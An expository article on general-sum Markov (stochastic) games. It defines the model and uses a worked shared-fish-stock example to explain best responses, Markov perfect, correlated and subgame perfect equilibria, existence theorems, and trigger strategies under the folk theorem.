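# General-sum Markov games and how they differ from cooperative game models

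## What a general-sum Markov game is

A general-sum Markov game is a mathematical model of several agents that act in a shared environment over time, each with its own reward. At every step, all the agents choose an action. Their actions and the current state determine each agent's reward and the probability of each next state. "General-sum" means that the model places no restriction on how the agents' rewards relate, so a step can be good for everyone, bad for everyone, or good for one agent and bad for another. Game theorists usually call the model a stochastic game. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* lists advertising and pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs among its uses. The model is also the standard setting for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the study of several programs that learn by trial and error in one environment.

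General-sum Markov games belong to non-cooperative game theory, in which an agreement binds agents only if the game's moves and rewards make keeping it worthwhile or unavoidable. Cooperative game models instead assume that agents can make enforceable agreements. The term "non-cooperative" doesn't imply that the agents are hostile to each other.

### From one agent to several

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a single agent. It has a set of states and a set of actions. For every state and action, a transition function gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function gives the agent a number. The agent tries to maximize the expected sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less than earlier ones. For example, a lone fisher might decide each season how much to catch. The state is the size of the fish stock, the reward is the catch, and a big catch now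 makes a small stock more likely next season. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

Littman (1994) notes in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* that every MDP has a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that no other policy can beat from any state. At least one such policy assigns a fixed action to each state, without using memory or randomness. But an MDP can represent other agents only as part of the environment, with behaviour that never changes, a view that Littman calls "solipsistic". It therefore can't represent a rival fisher who watches the first and adjusts.

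In a matrix game, several agents each make one choice simultaneously, and a table gives each agent's payoff for every combination of choices. In rock, paper, scissors, the table has nine cells, with payoffs of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Any fixed choice loses to an opponent who foresees it, so the safest policy is to pick each option with probability 1/3. A matrix game doesn't model time, so the players' choices can't change the table they face later.

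In a Markov game, each state has a table with one cell for every combination of the agents' actions. The cell gives each agent's payoff and the probabilities of the next state. If there is only one agent, or if every other agent has only one action, the game is an MDP. A game with a single state is a matrix game if it lasts one step and a repeated game if it lasts many. Board games with alternating turns are also Markov games, because White can be given a single action, waiting, in every state where Black is to move.

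### The definition

Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives the form now usual in machine learning. A Markov game with m agents and no last step is a tuple (S, A, P, r, γ, μ), where

- S is a finite set of states;
- A = A₁ × … × Aₘ is the set of joint actions, so that a joint action a lists one action for every agent, and agent i picks its own from the set Aᵢ;
- P(s′ | s, a) is the transition function, the probability that the next state is s′ when the current state is s and the agents play a;
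- r = (r₁, …, rₘ) is a list of reward functions, one per agent, and rᵢ(s, a) is what agent i receives when the agents play a in state s;
- γ is the discount factor, a number strictly between 0 and 1;
- μ is the probability distribution from which chance draws the first state.

At each step, the agents see the current state s, and each picks an action without seeing the others' choices. Each agent i then receives the reward rᵢ(s, a), and the next state is drawn at random from P. In the standard version, the agents also see everyone's actions afterward.

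Both rᵢ and P depend on the joint action, and agents affect one another only through these two functions. One agent can affect another immediately, by changing its reward in the current step, or later, by changing which state comes next. Matrix games have only the immediate effect, and much of what is particular to Markov games comes from the agents' influence on future states.

For example, two agents might draw on a shared stock, such as fish. The stock is either Full or Empty, and starts Full. At each step, each agent either restrains itself or takes from the stock.

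| Actions when the stock is Full | Reward to agent 1 | Reward to agent 2 | Chance that the stock empties |
|---|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| only agent 1 takes | 5 | 0 | 1/2 |
| only agent 2 takes | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| both take | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the stock is Empty, both agents get 0 whatever they do, and the stock is Full again in the next step. The discount factor is 0.9. This completes a general-sum Markov game with two states, two actions per agent, four joint actions, and a reward and a transition probability for each case.

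### Policies and values

The most general kind of policy can depend on everything that has happened so far. Farina defines two narrower kinds. A Markovian policy depends only on the current state and the number of steps that have passed, and a stationary policy depends only on the current state. For the shared stock, a stationary policy can be described by a single number, the probability of taking when the stock is Full, because actions in Empty have no effect. "Take if the other agent took the last time the stock was Full" is a history-dependent policy, because the current state does not include what the other agent did then.

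Policies may be random, and in some games they have to be. Littman's test case was a simplified football match between two players on a four-by-five grid. A player with the ball loses it by moving into its opponent's square. In some positions, a clever defender can therefore block an attacker with any fixed plan forever. The attacker can guarantee an opening only by choosing at random between standing still and moving.

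An agent's payoff from a whole run of play is the discounted sum of its rewards: the first reward counts in full, the next is multiplied by γ, the one after that by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 per cent of its full value. The discount can be read as impatience or, as Littman suggests, γ can be read as the probability that the game continues after the current move. Littman used the second reading in his experiments, where he learned policies with γ = 0.9 and then tested them in matches that had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a draw at every step. On that reading, a run of the shared stock lasts ten steps on average, and later rewards count for less only because the game may end before they arrive.

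The value Vᵢ(s) is the discounted sum that agent i can expect from state s onward, given the policies of all the agents. For stationary policies it satisfies the Bellman equation:

Vᵢ(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) · [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′) ]

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agents' policies together produce the joint action a in state s. The value of a state is the reward the agent expects now plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This gives one linear equation for each state. Farina shows that these equations have exactly one solution when γ is below 1, so we can find the value of given policies with ordinary algebra.

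Suppose that both agents always restrain. The stock never empties, and each agent's value from Full satisfies

V(Full) = 3 + 0.9 · V(Full), so V(Full) = 3 / 0.1 = 30.

Now suppose that both always take. The stock alternates between Full and Empty, and there are two equations:

V(Full) = 1 + 0.9 · V(Empty)
V(Empty) = 0 + 0.9 · V(Full)

Putting the second into the first gives V(Full) = 1 + 0.81 · V(Full), so V(Full) = 1 / 0.19, or about 5.26.

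Each agent earns almost six times as much under mutual restraint as when all agents always take. With γ read as the probability that play continues, play lasts ten steps on average. Agents that always restrain find the stock Full in all ten and earn 3 each time, for a total of 30. Agents that always take find it Full in only 5.26 of them and earn 1 each time. If the stock could never run out, always taking would earn each agent 10. So 20 of the roughly 25 lost comes from the payoffs in the table for Full, and the rest comes from the damage to the stock.

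The same method works for random policies. If each agent tosses a fair coin to choose its action whenever the stock is Full, its expected reward there is (3 + 5 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 2.25, and the stock empties with probability 1/2. The equation becomes V(Full) = 2.25 + 0.45 · V(Full) + 0.45 · V(Empty). Since V(Empty) is again 0.9 · V(Full), V(Full) is about 15.5 for each agent.

These figures are all values of pairs of policies. In a Markov game, an agent's policy has no value by itself, which is the biggest difference from an MDP. If agent 2's policy is fixed and stationary, agent 1 faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards and transition probabilities account for agent 2's behaviour. For instance, if agent 2 always restrains, agent 1 chooses in Full between a reward of 3, after which the stock is sure to last, and a reward of 5, after which it empties half the time. If agent 2's policy changes, so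 does agent 1's MDP. Littman concludes that in many Markov games no policy is best against every opponent, so "optimal" needs a new definition before anyone can look for an optimal policy.

### Zero-sum, common-reward and everything else

The difficulty of finding such a definition depends on how the agents' rewards are related. Two special cases have their own literature. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero in every state and for every joint action, so with two agents, one's gain is the other's loss. In a common-reward game, all agents receive the same reward. General-sum games include both cases and all others. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) has a separate chapter on learning in each class.

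Changing only the rewards, and keeping the same states, actions and transitions, can turn the shared-stock game into either special case. It becomes a common-reward game if the agents split the total catch evenly, and a zero-sum game if each agent's reward is its own catch minus the other's.

| Actions in Full | Original | Even split | Lead over the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| both restrain | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
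| only agent 1 takes | 5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5 | 5, −5 |
| both take | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

With an even split, the agents have no conflict. Both want what a single planner controlling both would want, and any remaining difficulty is one of coordination. (Machine-learning papers call such games "cooperative", but game theorists use the word differently.) When only the lead counts, the agents have nothing to gain together. Each gets 0 whether both always restrain or both always take, and the state of the stock matters only because it affects their chances of getting ahead. Littman, who studied only two-player zero-sum games, acknowledged that this restriction makes it impossible to study cooperation. In the original game, the rewards in Full add up to 6, 5 or 2, depending on what the agents do. The agents share an interest in keeping the total high but have opposed interests in how it is divided.

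Larger games often mix the types. Yang and colleagues describe the video game Dota 2 as a zero-sum contest between two teams of five, in which each player has to work with four teammates against five opponents. The convenient properties of zero-sum games hold only for two players. Any general-sum game for m agents becomes a zero-sum game for m + 1 if we add an idle agent with a single action and a reward equal to minus the sum of everyone else's, but this doesn't make the original agents' problem any easier.

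Agents in a general-sum game need not be selfish, because each reward function is supposed to contain everything that agent cares about. If agent 1 minds when agent 2 goes hungry, r₁ should include that. The even split represents the case where each agent cares about the other's catch exactly as much as its own.

### A last step, and a hidden state

Two variations on the definition are common. The first gives the game a known last step. With a finite horizon of H steps, the sum of rewards cannot grow without limit, so γ may equal 1. But policies now need to depend on how many steps remain. In the last step of the shared stock example, an agent has no future rewards to protect and gets more by taking than by restraining, whatever the other agent does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0). With many steps left, it has at least a reason to hold back. Farina notes that stationary policies are typically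 not optimal in finite-horizon games.

In the other variation, a partially observable stochastic game, the state is hidden. Each agent receives only its own observation, such as the size of its last catch, and has to act on the history of what it has observed. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) builds up to this model from matrix games (which it calls normal-form games), through repeated games and then stochastic games. What players know about the state matters even in very small games. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* studies a game similar to the shared-stock example, with and without information about the state. Two players move between a richer and a poorer state, and in both states each can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other a larger benefit. Their actions affect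 the probability that they will be in the richer state in the next round.

### Where the model came from

*Stochastic Games* (Shapley, 1953) introduced the model, which Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call the first general dynamic model of a game. Shapley's version was narrower than the modern one. As Kalogiannis (2021) describes it in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, it has two players, and each state has a table whose cells hold payments from one player to the other, so the game is zero-sum. Every cell also carries a positive probability that the game stops, which takes the place of a discount factor. If M is the largest possible payment and s the smallest chance of stopping, neither player can expect to win or lose more than M/s in total. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game* adds that play is then certain to end after finitely many steps.

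The discounted game is the special case in which the chance of stopping is 1 − γ everywhere. The same bound holds with general rewards. In the shared stock example, the largest reward is 5 and the chance of stopping is 0.1, so no agent's value can exceed 50, however it and its partner behave. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped Shapley's condition and covered play that never ends.

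In 1964, Fink and Takahashi separately extended the model to any finite number of agents and any rewards. Both proved that such a game always has an equilibrium in stationary policies, meaning that no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Computer scientists came to the model much later, through reinforcement learning. Littman's *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"* traces his work on it to a sumo-wrestling video game that his mentor had designed. He wanted a program to learn the game, but saw that the reinforcement-learning method of the day, which looks for one best action per state, could never learn to bluff. That led him to game theory and to the 1994 paper, which brought Markov games into reinforcement learning as an extension of MDPs. He later found out that the model already had a better-known name, and that Shapley's 1953 results were older than the MDP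 itself, which he dates to 1957. He concluded that "MDPs are a restriction of Markov/stochastic games".

Littman had also planned to cover general-sum games, but put them off until the next deadline. Hu and Wellman published a learning method for general-sum games in 1998, but it ran into difficulties in games with more than one equilibrium. After several more papers of his own on general-sum games, Littman wrote that it is "not really clear" whether anyone can meaningfully solve them.

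### What the definition leaves out

Agents in a Markov game can choose only the actions in their action sets, and those actions have only the effects that r and P give them. In the shared-stock example, the only actions are restrain and take, so the agents cannot talk. Adding a "promise to restrain" action would not bind anyone unless it changed a reward or a transition. An agent that had promised could still take, and would still get 5 if its partner restrained.

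A contract with a penalty requires extra states that record who has signed and a reward function that subtracts the fine from a signatory that takes. Side payments have to be actions as well. A lone taker can give part of its 5 to the other agent only if the game includes an action that lowers the taker's reward and raises the other agent's. The modeller can add contracts and side payments to the game, but the agents cannot use them otherwise.

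Binding agreements can also be introduced through the solution concept, leaving the game itself unchanged. Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) define a cooperative solution for a stochastic game with the usual states, actions, payoffs and transitions. The solution assumes that players can make binding agreements, although no move in the game lets them do so. Without some way to make binding agreements, each of the two agents at the shared stock controls only its own policy, even though both can see that 30 is better than 5.26.

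## Equilibrium when agents respond only to the current state

When the other agents' policies are fixed and stationary, an agent faces an MDP, and game theorists call an optimal policy for that MDP a best response. Write π₋ᵢ for the policies of all agents except i, and Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for agent i's value from state s. Then πᵢ is a best response to π₋ᵢ if

Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every state s and every policy πᵢ′.

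The alternative πᵢ′ may depend on the whole history of play, but agent i gains nothing from this against stationary opponents, because the past doesn't help predict what they will do next.

In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the others. Nash, in *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, introduced the idea for games in which each player chooses once. A Markov game has many possible starting points, so there are two versions of the condition. The weaker one compares values only on average over the distribution μ of the first state:

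Σₛ μ(s) · Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Σₛ μ(s) · Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′.

A Markov perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that depend only on the current state and satisfy the inequality from every state separately. The difference from a Nash equilibrium for the start distribution μ matters in states that play rarely or never reaches. Under the weaker Nash condition, an agent's policy may act against its own interest in those states, and the threat of this may keep the other agents away from them. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) gives the example of a robot that drifts off its planned path. A Nash equilibrium for the planned start doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour from the state the robot drifts into. For stationary policies, the two conditions coincide if μ gives every state a positive probability.

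### Testing one step at a time

Checking a policy against every alternative looks hopeless, since there are infinitely many. Fortunately, it is enough to check deviations that last a single step. Suppose that agent i chooses action aᵢ now, and that everyone, including agent i, follows the given policies afterward. Agent i can then expect

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) · [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · Vᵢ(s′) ],

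where the first sum runs over the other agents' actions a₋ᵢ. Stationary policies form a Markov perfect equilibrium exactly when Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ≤ Vᵢ(s) for every agent, state and action. Farina derives this from the theory of MDPs: the inequalities together amount to the Bellman equation for an optimal policy in agent i's MDP.

We can also show this directly. Suppose some long deviation increases the agent's return. Rewards in the distant future count for little, so a deviation that stops after finitely many steps must also increase it. But by the test, the last step of that deviation gains nothing, so the agent can drop it without loss. The same is then true of the step before, and so on until no deviation remains, which contradicts the assumption that deviating increased the return.

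Now apply the test to the shared stock. Under mutual restraint, each agent's value is 30 from Full and 0.9 · 30 = 27 from Empty. An agent that takes once and then goes back to restraining expects

5 + 0.9 · (½ · 30 + ½ · 27) = 30.65.

This is more than 30, so mutual restraint is not an equilibrium in stationary policies. An agent that takes every time does even better. Its value satisfies V = 5 + 0.9 · (½ · V + ½ · 0.9 · V), so V = 5 / 0.145, or about 34.5.

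Agents who respond only to the current state don't hold back, however patient they are. Taking once raises an agent's reward by 5 − 3 = 2. It also creates a one-in-two chance that the stock will be Empty in the next step. The stock recovers quickly, so the agent loses only one step's reward of 3 if this happens. The expected loss, discounted by one step, is ½ · 3 · γ = 1.5γ, which is less than the gain of 2 for every γ below 1.

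Mutual taking passes the test. Its value is 5.26 from Full and 4.74 from Empty. An agent that restrains once in Full against a taker gets nothing now and expects 0.9 · (½ · 5.26 + ½ · 4.74) = 4.5, which is less than 5.26. This also holds for every γ below 1.

There is no other stationary equilibrium. Suppose that agent 2 takes with probability q whenever the stock is Full. By taking rather than restraining, agent 1 gains 2 if agent 2 restrains and 1 if agent 2 takes, an average of 2 − q. Taking also raises the chance of depletion by ½ in both cases. An agent that restrains averages at most 3(1 − q) per step against this opponent, so the expected loss from depletion is at most 1.5γ(1 − q), which is always smaller than the gain. Taking is therefore the only best response to any stationary policy. The shared stock is a social dilemma because each agent gets 5.26 by following its own incentives,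 when both could have had 30. Policies that react to the other agent's earlier actions can change this, but they are not stationary.

### Why a stationary equilibrium always exists

By Fink and Takahashi's theorem, every finite discounted game has an equilibrium in stationary policies. This isn't obvious, because each agent's best response depends on the other agents' policies, so agents that keep adjusting to one another might never settle. Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, showed that there is at least one set of stationary policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own.

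The proof starts from an arbitrary list x of stationary policies, one per agent. For each agent, Fink computes the value of the best response to the others' policies in x, using an operator that takes a guess at the values in all states and returns an improved guess. The improved guess is the most the agent can get by choosing optimally now and then collecting the guessed values, discounted. If two guesses differ by at most d, the improved guesses differ by at most γd. Repeating the operation therefore shrinks the difference toward zero, so all guesses converge to the same list of values.

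Fink then defines the best-response map φ, which sends x to the set of lists of policies that attain these values. This set is convex because each agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities, so any random mixture of equally good actions is just as good. The map is also continuous in the sense that if a sequence of lists approaches x, and best responses to them approach y, then y is a best response to x. These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, so some x belongs to its own set φ(x). In that x, every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies from every state.

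The map is easy to picture if an Empty stock recovers with probability ½ at each step instead of immediately. An agent that takes once against a restrainer still gains 2, but now loses about 2.45 in expectation because depletion lasts longer, so its best response is to restrain. If the other agent takes with a probability above about 0.15, the best response switches to taking. At the switching point, restraining, taking and every mixture of the two are equally good. Without the mixtures, the best response would jump from restraining to taking, and the argument would not yield an equilibrium in rock, paper, scissors, where the only equilibrium is a mixture.

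Takahashi (1964), in *Equilibrium Points of Stochastic Non-Cooperative n-Person Games*, published a closely related proof in the same journal. He allowed agents infinitely many actions, such as any catch between zero and some limit, provided that the set of actions is compact and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. Infinite action sets make the sets of policies much larger, so he needed the more general fixed-point theorem of Fan and Glicksberg. Like Shapley, he assumed a chance of stopping at every step instead of discounting.

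Later proofs use an ordinary function instead of the set-valued map. Farina's function moves probability toward every action whose Q exceeds the agent's current value V, and leaves the policy unchanged if there is no such action. This function is continuous, so the simpler Brouwer theorem guarantees a fixed point. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* also uses Brouwer's theorem.

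Barakat and colleagues extended the earlier use of Brouwer's theorem to a wider class of games, the convex Markov games that Gemp and colleagues introduced in 2025. In these games, an agent's payoff can be any concave function of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, not only a sum of rewards. For example, an agent might aim to visit all states evenly or to match an expert's behaviour. Fink's argument fails here at two points, because the best-response policies no longer form a convex set and the operator on values is no longer available. Gemp and colleagues had proved that equilibria exist with a theorem that allows some non-convex sets, but their proof gave little information about what the equilibria look like.

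Barakat and colleagues instead prove that equilibria exist by using the gradient of each agent's payoff with respect to its own action probabilities, with the other agents' policies held fixed. They show that the most an agent could gain by changing its policy is at most a constant times the largest gain estimated from this gradient. So if no agent can improve by a small step, no agent can improve at all, which is not true in most problems. The Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the policies that stay unchanged when each agent takes a small step in the direction that raises its own payoff fastest, and Brouwer's theorem guarantees that at least one exists.

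The argument requires every state to have a positive chance of being visited, which holds if play may start anywhere. The paper then obtains a Markov perfect equilibrium by letting the starting distribution concentrate on a single state. It also shows that an equilibrium for one distribution that covers all states is an equilibrium for every other such distribution, so the same policies work from all states. For ordinary Markov games, this gives a new proof of Fink's theorem and a local description of the equilibria. The proof doesn't imply that agents who keep taking such steps will reach an equilibrium, and the paper establishes convergence only for games in which a single function tracks every agent's gain from changing its policy.

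### Many equilibria, and no way to combine them

Fink's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but it implies nothing about how many there are or how good they are. The slowly recovering stock has three stationary equilibria:

| Policies in Full, slowly recovering stock | Value to each agent from Full |
|---|---|
| both always restrain | 30 |
| each takes with probability of about 0.15 | about 22.6 |
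| both always take | about 3.8 |

Both agents prefer the first equilibrium. But an agent that expects the other to take does best by taking too, and the model doesn't specify what an agent should expect. In other games, the agents disagree about which equilibrium is best, so they might not settle on one even if they could talk.

Two-player zero-sum games don't have this problem. Li, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Memory Efficient Self-Play Algorithm for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, state the property that makes them easier:

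max over π₁ of min over π₂ of V₁(s; π₁, π₂) = min over π₂ of max over π₁ of V₁(s; π₁, π₂).

The left side is the most that agent 1 can guarantee itself whatever agent 2 does, and the right side is the lowest value to which agent 2 can limit agent 1. Because the two are equal, every equilibrium has the same value, and each agent's equilibrium policy secures that value whatever the other agent does. Pairing agent 1's policy from one equilibrium with agent 2's policy from another also gives an equilibrium, so each agent can compute its policy without knowing which equilibrium the other has chosen.

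This does not hold in general-sum games. At the slowly recovering stock, suppose that agent 1 plays its part of the first equilibrium and always restrains, while agent 2 plays its part of the last one and always takes. Agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 27.5. Each could do better by switching, agent 1 to taking and agent 2 to restraining, so the two policies don't form an equilibrium together even though each belongs to one. An equilibrium policy for a general-sum game is therefore good only if the other agents follow the matching policies, and someone or something has to coordinate them.

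### Correlated equilibrium and the source of the signal

Agents could use a shared random signal instead of randomizing independently. A correlated policy gives, for each state, a probability distribution over joint actions. A device draws a joint action from this distribution and recommends to each agent its own part. Agents don't have to comply, so the policy is an equilibrium only if no agent expects to gain by deviating from its recommendations.

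In a correlated equilibrium, no agent gains by altering its response to the recommendations it gets. *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) formalizes this with a strategy modification φᵢ, a rule that replaces each recommended action with an action of agent i's choice and may also use the history of play. A correlated policy π is a correlated equilibrium if

Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; φᵢ ∘ π) for every agent i and every modification φᵢ,

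where φᵢ ∘ π means that the device draws from π and agent i then applies φᵢ. The condition may cover every state s or only the starting state, as with Nash equilibrium.

A coarse correlated equilibrium has to withstand less. The agent decides before it sees any recommendation, and its only alternative is to ignore the device altogether and use a policy πᵢ′ of its own:

Vᵢ(s; π) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every policy πᵢ′.

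Here π₋ᵢ is what the others do when they follow their recommendations. Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games*, point out that such a deviation is weak, because an agent that leaves the device loses all its gains from coordination in every state at once. Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, and every correlated equilibrium is a coarse correlated equilibrium, as *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) notes. By Fink's theorem, all three therefore exist in stationary form.

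A signal can bring real gains. In a variant of the game with the original stock, which recovers in one step, nets tangle when both agents take, so each gets −2 instead of 1. This game again has three stationary Nash equilibria. In two of them, one agent always takes and has a value of 34.5, while the other always restrains and has a value of 0. In the third, each agent takes with probability about 0.29 and has a value of about 19.

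Suppose a device instructs the agents whenever the stock is Full. With probability 1/2 it tells both to restrain, with probability 1/4 it tells only agent 1 to take, and with probability 1/4 it tells only agent 2 to take. If both comply, each has a value of about 22.4. An agent told to restrain knows there is a one-in-three chance that the other was told to take. It expects 21.9 if it complies and 21.5 if it takes, because taking risks a tangle. An agent told to take knows that the other will restrain, so it expects 24.2 if it complies and 23.2 if it restrains. Both therefore comply, and their combined value is higher than in any of the three Nash equilibria.

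(In this game, the coarse condition is exactly as strict as the full one. Each agent has two actions and only one state in which they matter, so an agent that disregards one of the two recommendations always does the same thing and has no use for the device. The two conditions come apart when there are more actions or more states.)

The example also shows that the device must keep its recommendations private. An agent that learned that *both* had been told to restrain would take, because it would gain 2 now and lose only about 1 in expectation. Privacy requires a mediator whom both agents trust to draw fairly and to keep each one's recommendation from the other. The agents can't easily play this role themselves. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games* (2021) instead assumes that the agents have a common random seed, from which each computes its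 part. Such a seed is easy to provide for programs that share a designer. But an agent that knows the seed and the rule can also work out the others' recommendations, and it may gain by deviating after seeing them, even when the coarse condition holds.

The device above draws a new signal at every step, using only the current state. A seed drawn once at the start could instead select a whole set of policies, linking the agents' behaviour across states and across visits to the same state. Farina and colleagues stress that the resulting equilibrium belongs to a richer class than the stationary one, and the difference matters for computation.

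In either case, the modeller has to add the signal to the game, for example by including a public coin toss in the state. The agents can still ignore the signal.

### When long-run averages replace discounting

Every existence result so far relies on discounting or on a chance that play stops. For a system that runs indefinitely, average reward per step may seem a more natural way to judge a policy. In the original shared-stock example, mutual restraint averages 3 and mutual taking averages ½, but an agent that always takes while the other restrains averages 3⅓, so mutual restraint is still not an equilibrium.

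The shared stock is an easy case because it always becomes Full again. Suppose instead that an Empty stock never recovers. If both agents restrain forever, each averages 3. If one of them takes with probability 0.001 at each step, the stock is certain to run out eventually, and both average 0. The same drop occurs for any positive probability, however small. Fink's proof requires values that change continuously with the policies, so it doesn't cover this case. Discounting removes this sudden drop because a loss that is likely to come very late barely affects the discounted value.

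Fixed-point arguments still work in games where such jumps cannot occur. For example, *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward* (2025) uses Kakutani's theorem to obtain stationary equilibria in a class of average-reward games with uncertain transition probabilities. In general, researchers have had to give up stationary policies and settle for ε-equilibria, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a natural horizon, since agents must still weigh the near future against the distant one but nothing fixes how far ahead they should look.

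Flesch and Solan (2022) review earlier existence results in *Equilibrium in Two-Player Stochastic Games with Shift-Invariant Payoffs*. Mertens and Neyman proved in 1981 that ε-equilibria exist in two-player zero-sum games, using strategies whose actions may depend on the entire history. Vieille extended the result to all two-player general-sum games in 2000. Both results are stronger than necessary, because the same strategies are also nearly in equilibrium in every long enough finite game. Flesch and Solan showed that two-player games also have ε-equilibria for a much larger family of payoffs, those that don't change when one removes the beginning of the play.

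For three or more players, nobody knows whether such an equilibrium always exists. Solan and Vieille (2025), in *Undiscounted Equilibrium in Positive Recursive Absorbing Games with Non-Rectangular Absorption Structure*, call this one of the main open problems in game theory, and *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games* (2026) still lists it as open. Existence has been proved for some classes of games. Solan and Vieille study games with a single state that play can leave but never re-enter, in which the players get nothing until they leave and a positive payoff when they do. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the set of joint actions that keep the game going meets a certain condition. Roughly, wherever play can continue, there must be a point where several players could end the game by acting together, but none of them could end it alone.

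A companion paper drops both this condition and the restriction to a single state, but only for players who have access to a public signal. Nobody has shown that these games have an equilibrium without such a signal, so the signal does more here than improve on equilibria that the players already had.

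## How repeated play can sustain cooperation without binding agreements

At the shared stock, agents that respond only to the current state end up with 5.26 each, because nothing they do now changes how the other will behave the next time the stock is Full. History-dependent policies remove this limit. Flesch and Solan define a history as the list of states and joint actions so far, ending with the current state:

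h = (s¹, a¹, s², a², …, sᵗ).

A history-dependent policy assigns a probability distribution over actions to every history. The rest of the game after a history is itself a game, called a subgame, which starts in the history's last state.

A Nash equilibrium can depend on threats that nobody would want to carry out, and subgame perfection rules out such equilibria. Policies form a subgame perfect equilibrium if, after every history, including those that arise only when someone deviates, they form a Nash equilibrium of the remaining subgame. Every Markov perfect equilibrium is a subgame perfect equilibrium whose policies depend only on the current state. The one-step test from the previous section still works if we apply it after every history instead of in every state.

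### The trigger policy

Suppose each agent's rule is to restrain until someone takes, and then to take forever. If both follow it, each gets 30.

An agent that takes gets 5 immediately. The stock is then Full or Empty with equal probability, and both agents take from then on. The deviator's future payoffs are worth 5.26 if the stock is Full and 4.74 if it is Empty, which average 5, or 4.5 after discounting. The deviator therefore gets 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 instead of 30.

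For a general discount factor, mutual taking is worth 1/(1 − γ²) from Full and γ/(1 − γ²) from Empty. The average of the two is 1/(2(1 − γ)), so deviating doesn't pay if

3/(1 − γ) ≥ 5 + γ/(2(1 − γ)).

Multiplying by 1 − γ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4.5γ, or γ ≥ 4/9. If γ is the probability that play continues, this threshold corresponds to an average length of only 1.8 steps. Cooperation is slightly easier to sustain because the stock can run out, which makes the punishment harsher. If the stock could never run out, mutual taking would give each agent a reward of 1 at every step, and the agents would need γ ≥ 1/2.

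The threat is also credible because mutual taking is the game's stationary equilibrium. An agent that expects to be punished does best by taking too, so the trigger policy is subgame perfect whenever γ ≥ 4/9.

In the variant where nets tangle and mutual taking gives each agent −2, the same rule fails this requirement. It is still a Nash equilibrium, since a deviator would expect 5 − 9 = −4. But once the punishment starts, each agent would rather restrain and get 0 than keep taking and get −2. The agents can fix this by switching to a different stationary equilibrium, in which the deviator always restrains and the other agent always takes. The deviator then gets 5 in total, still far below 30.

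### The minmax value and the folk theorem

How severe can a punishment be? The minmax value of agent i is the lowest value to which the others can hold it when it responds as well as it can:

mᵢ(s) = min over π₋ᵢ of max over πᵢ of Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ).

In the shared-stock game, if agent 2 always takes, agent 1's best response is worth 5.26 from Full. Agent 2 can't push this value any lower, because agent 1 can always take too. Agent 1 then gets 1 when agent 2 takes and 5 when agent 2 restrains, and restraint also leaves the stock in better condition. Agent 1's minmax value is therefore 5.26 from Full and 4.74 from Empty.

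No equilibrium can give an agent less than its minmax value, because the agent could do better by responding optimally. The trigger policy already punishes deviation by holding the agent to this value, so no harsher punishment is possible. Therefore, below γ = 4/9, no history-dependent policy can sustain permanent restraint.

Folk theorems show that, for patient agents, the minmax value is nearly the only limit on what an equilibrium can pay. (Game theorists knew the original result long before anyone published it, hence the name.) They measure payoffs as averages per step, (1 − γ)Vᵢ, which stay finite as γ approaches 1. A list of averages is feasible if some joint behaviour, possibly coordinated by a public coin toss, produces it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, state the basic version for a repeated game,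 which has only one state:

for every feasible v with vᵢ > mᵢ for all i, there is a Nash equilibrium with average payoffs v whenever γ is close enough to 1.

Here mᵢ is also an average per step. The agents play whatever produces v until one of them deviates, then hold the deviator to its minmax value forever. The deviator gains for one step and loses in every later one, so a patient agent complies.

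In a subgame perfect equilibrium, the punishers must have a reason to punish, since lowering another agent's payoff can also lower their own. Friedman avoided this problem by having everyone switch to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, as the trigger policy does, but this can only support payoffs above those of that equilibrium. With two players, Fudenberg and Maskin instead have both minmax each other for a fixed number of steps and then return to normal play. If either player deviates during the punishment, it starts again.

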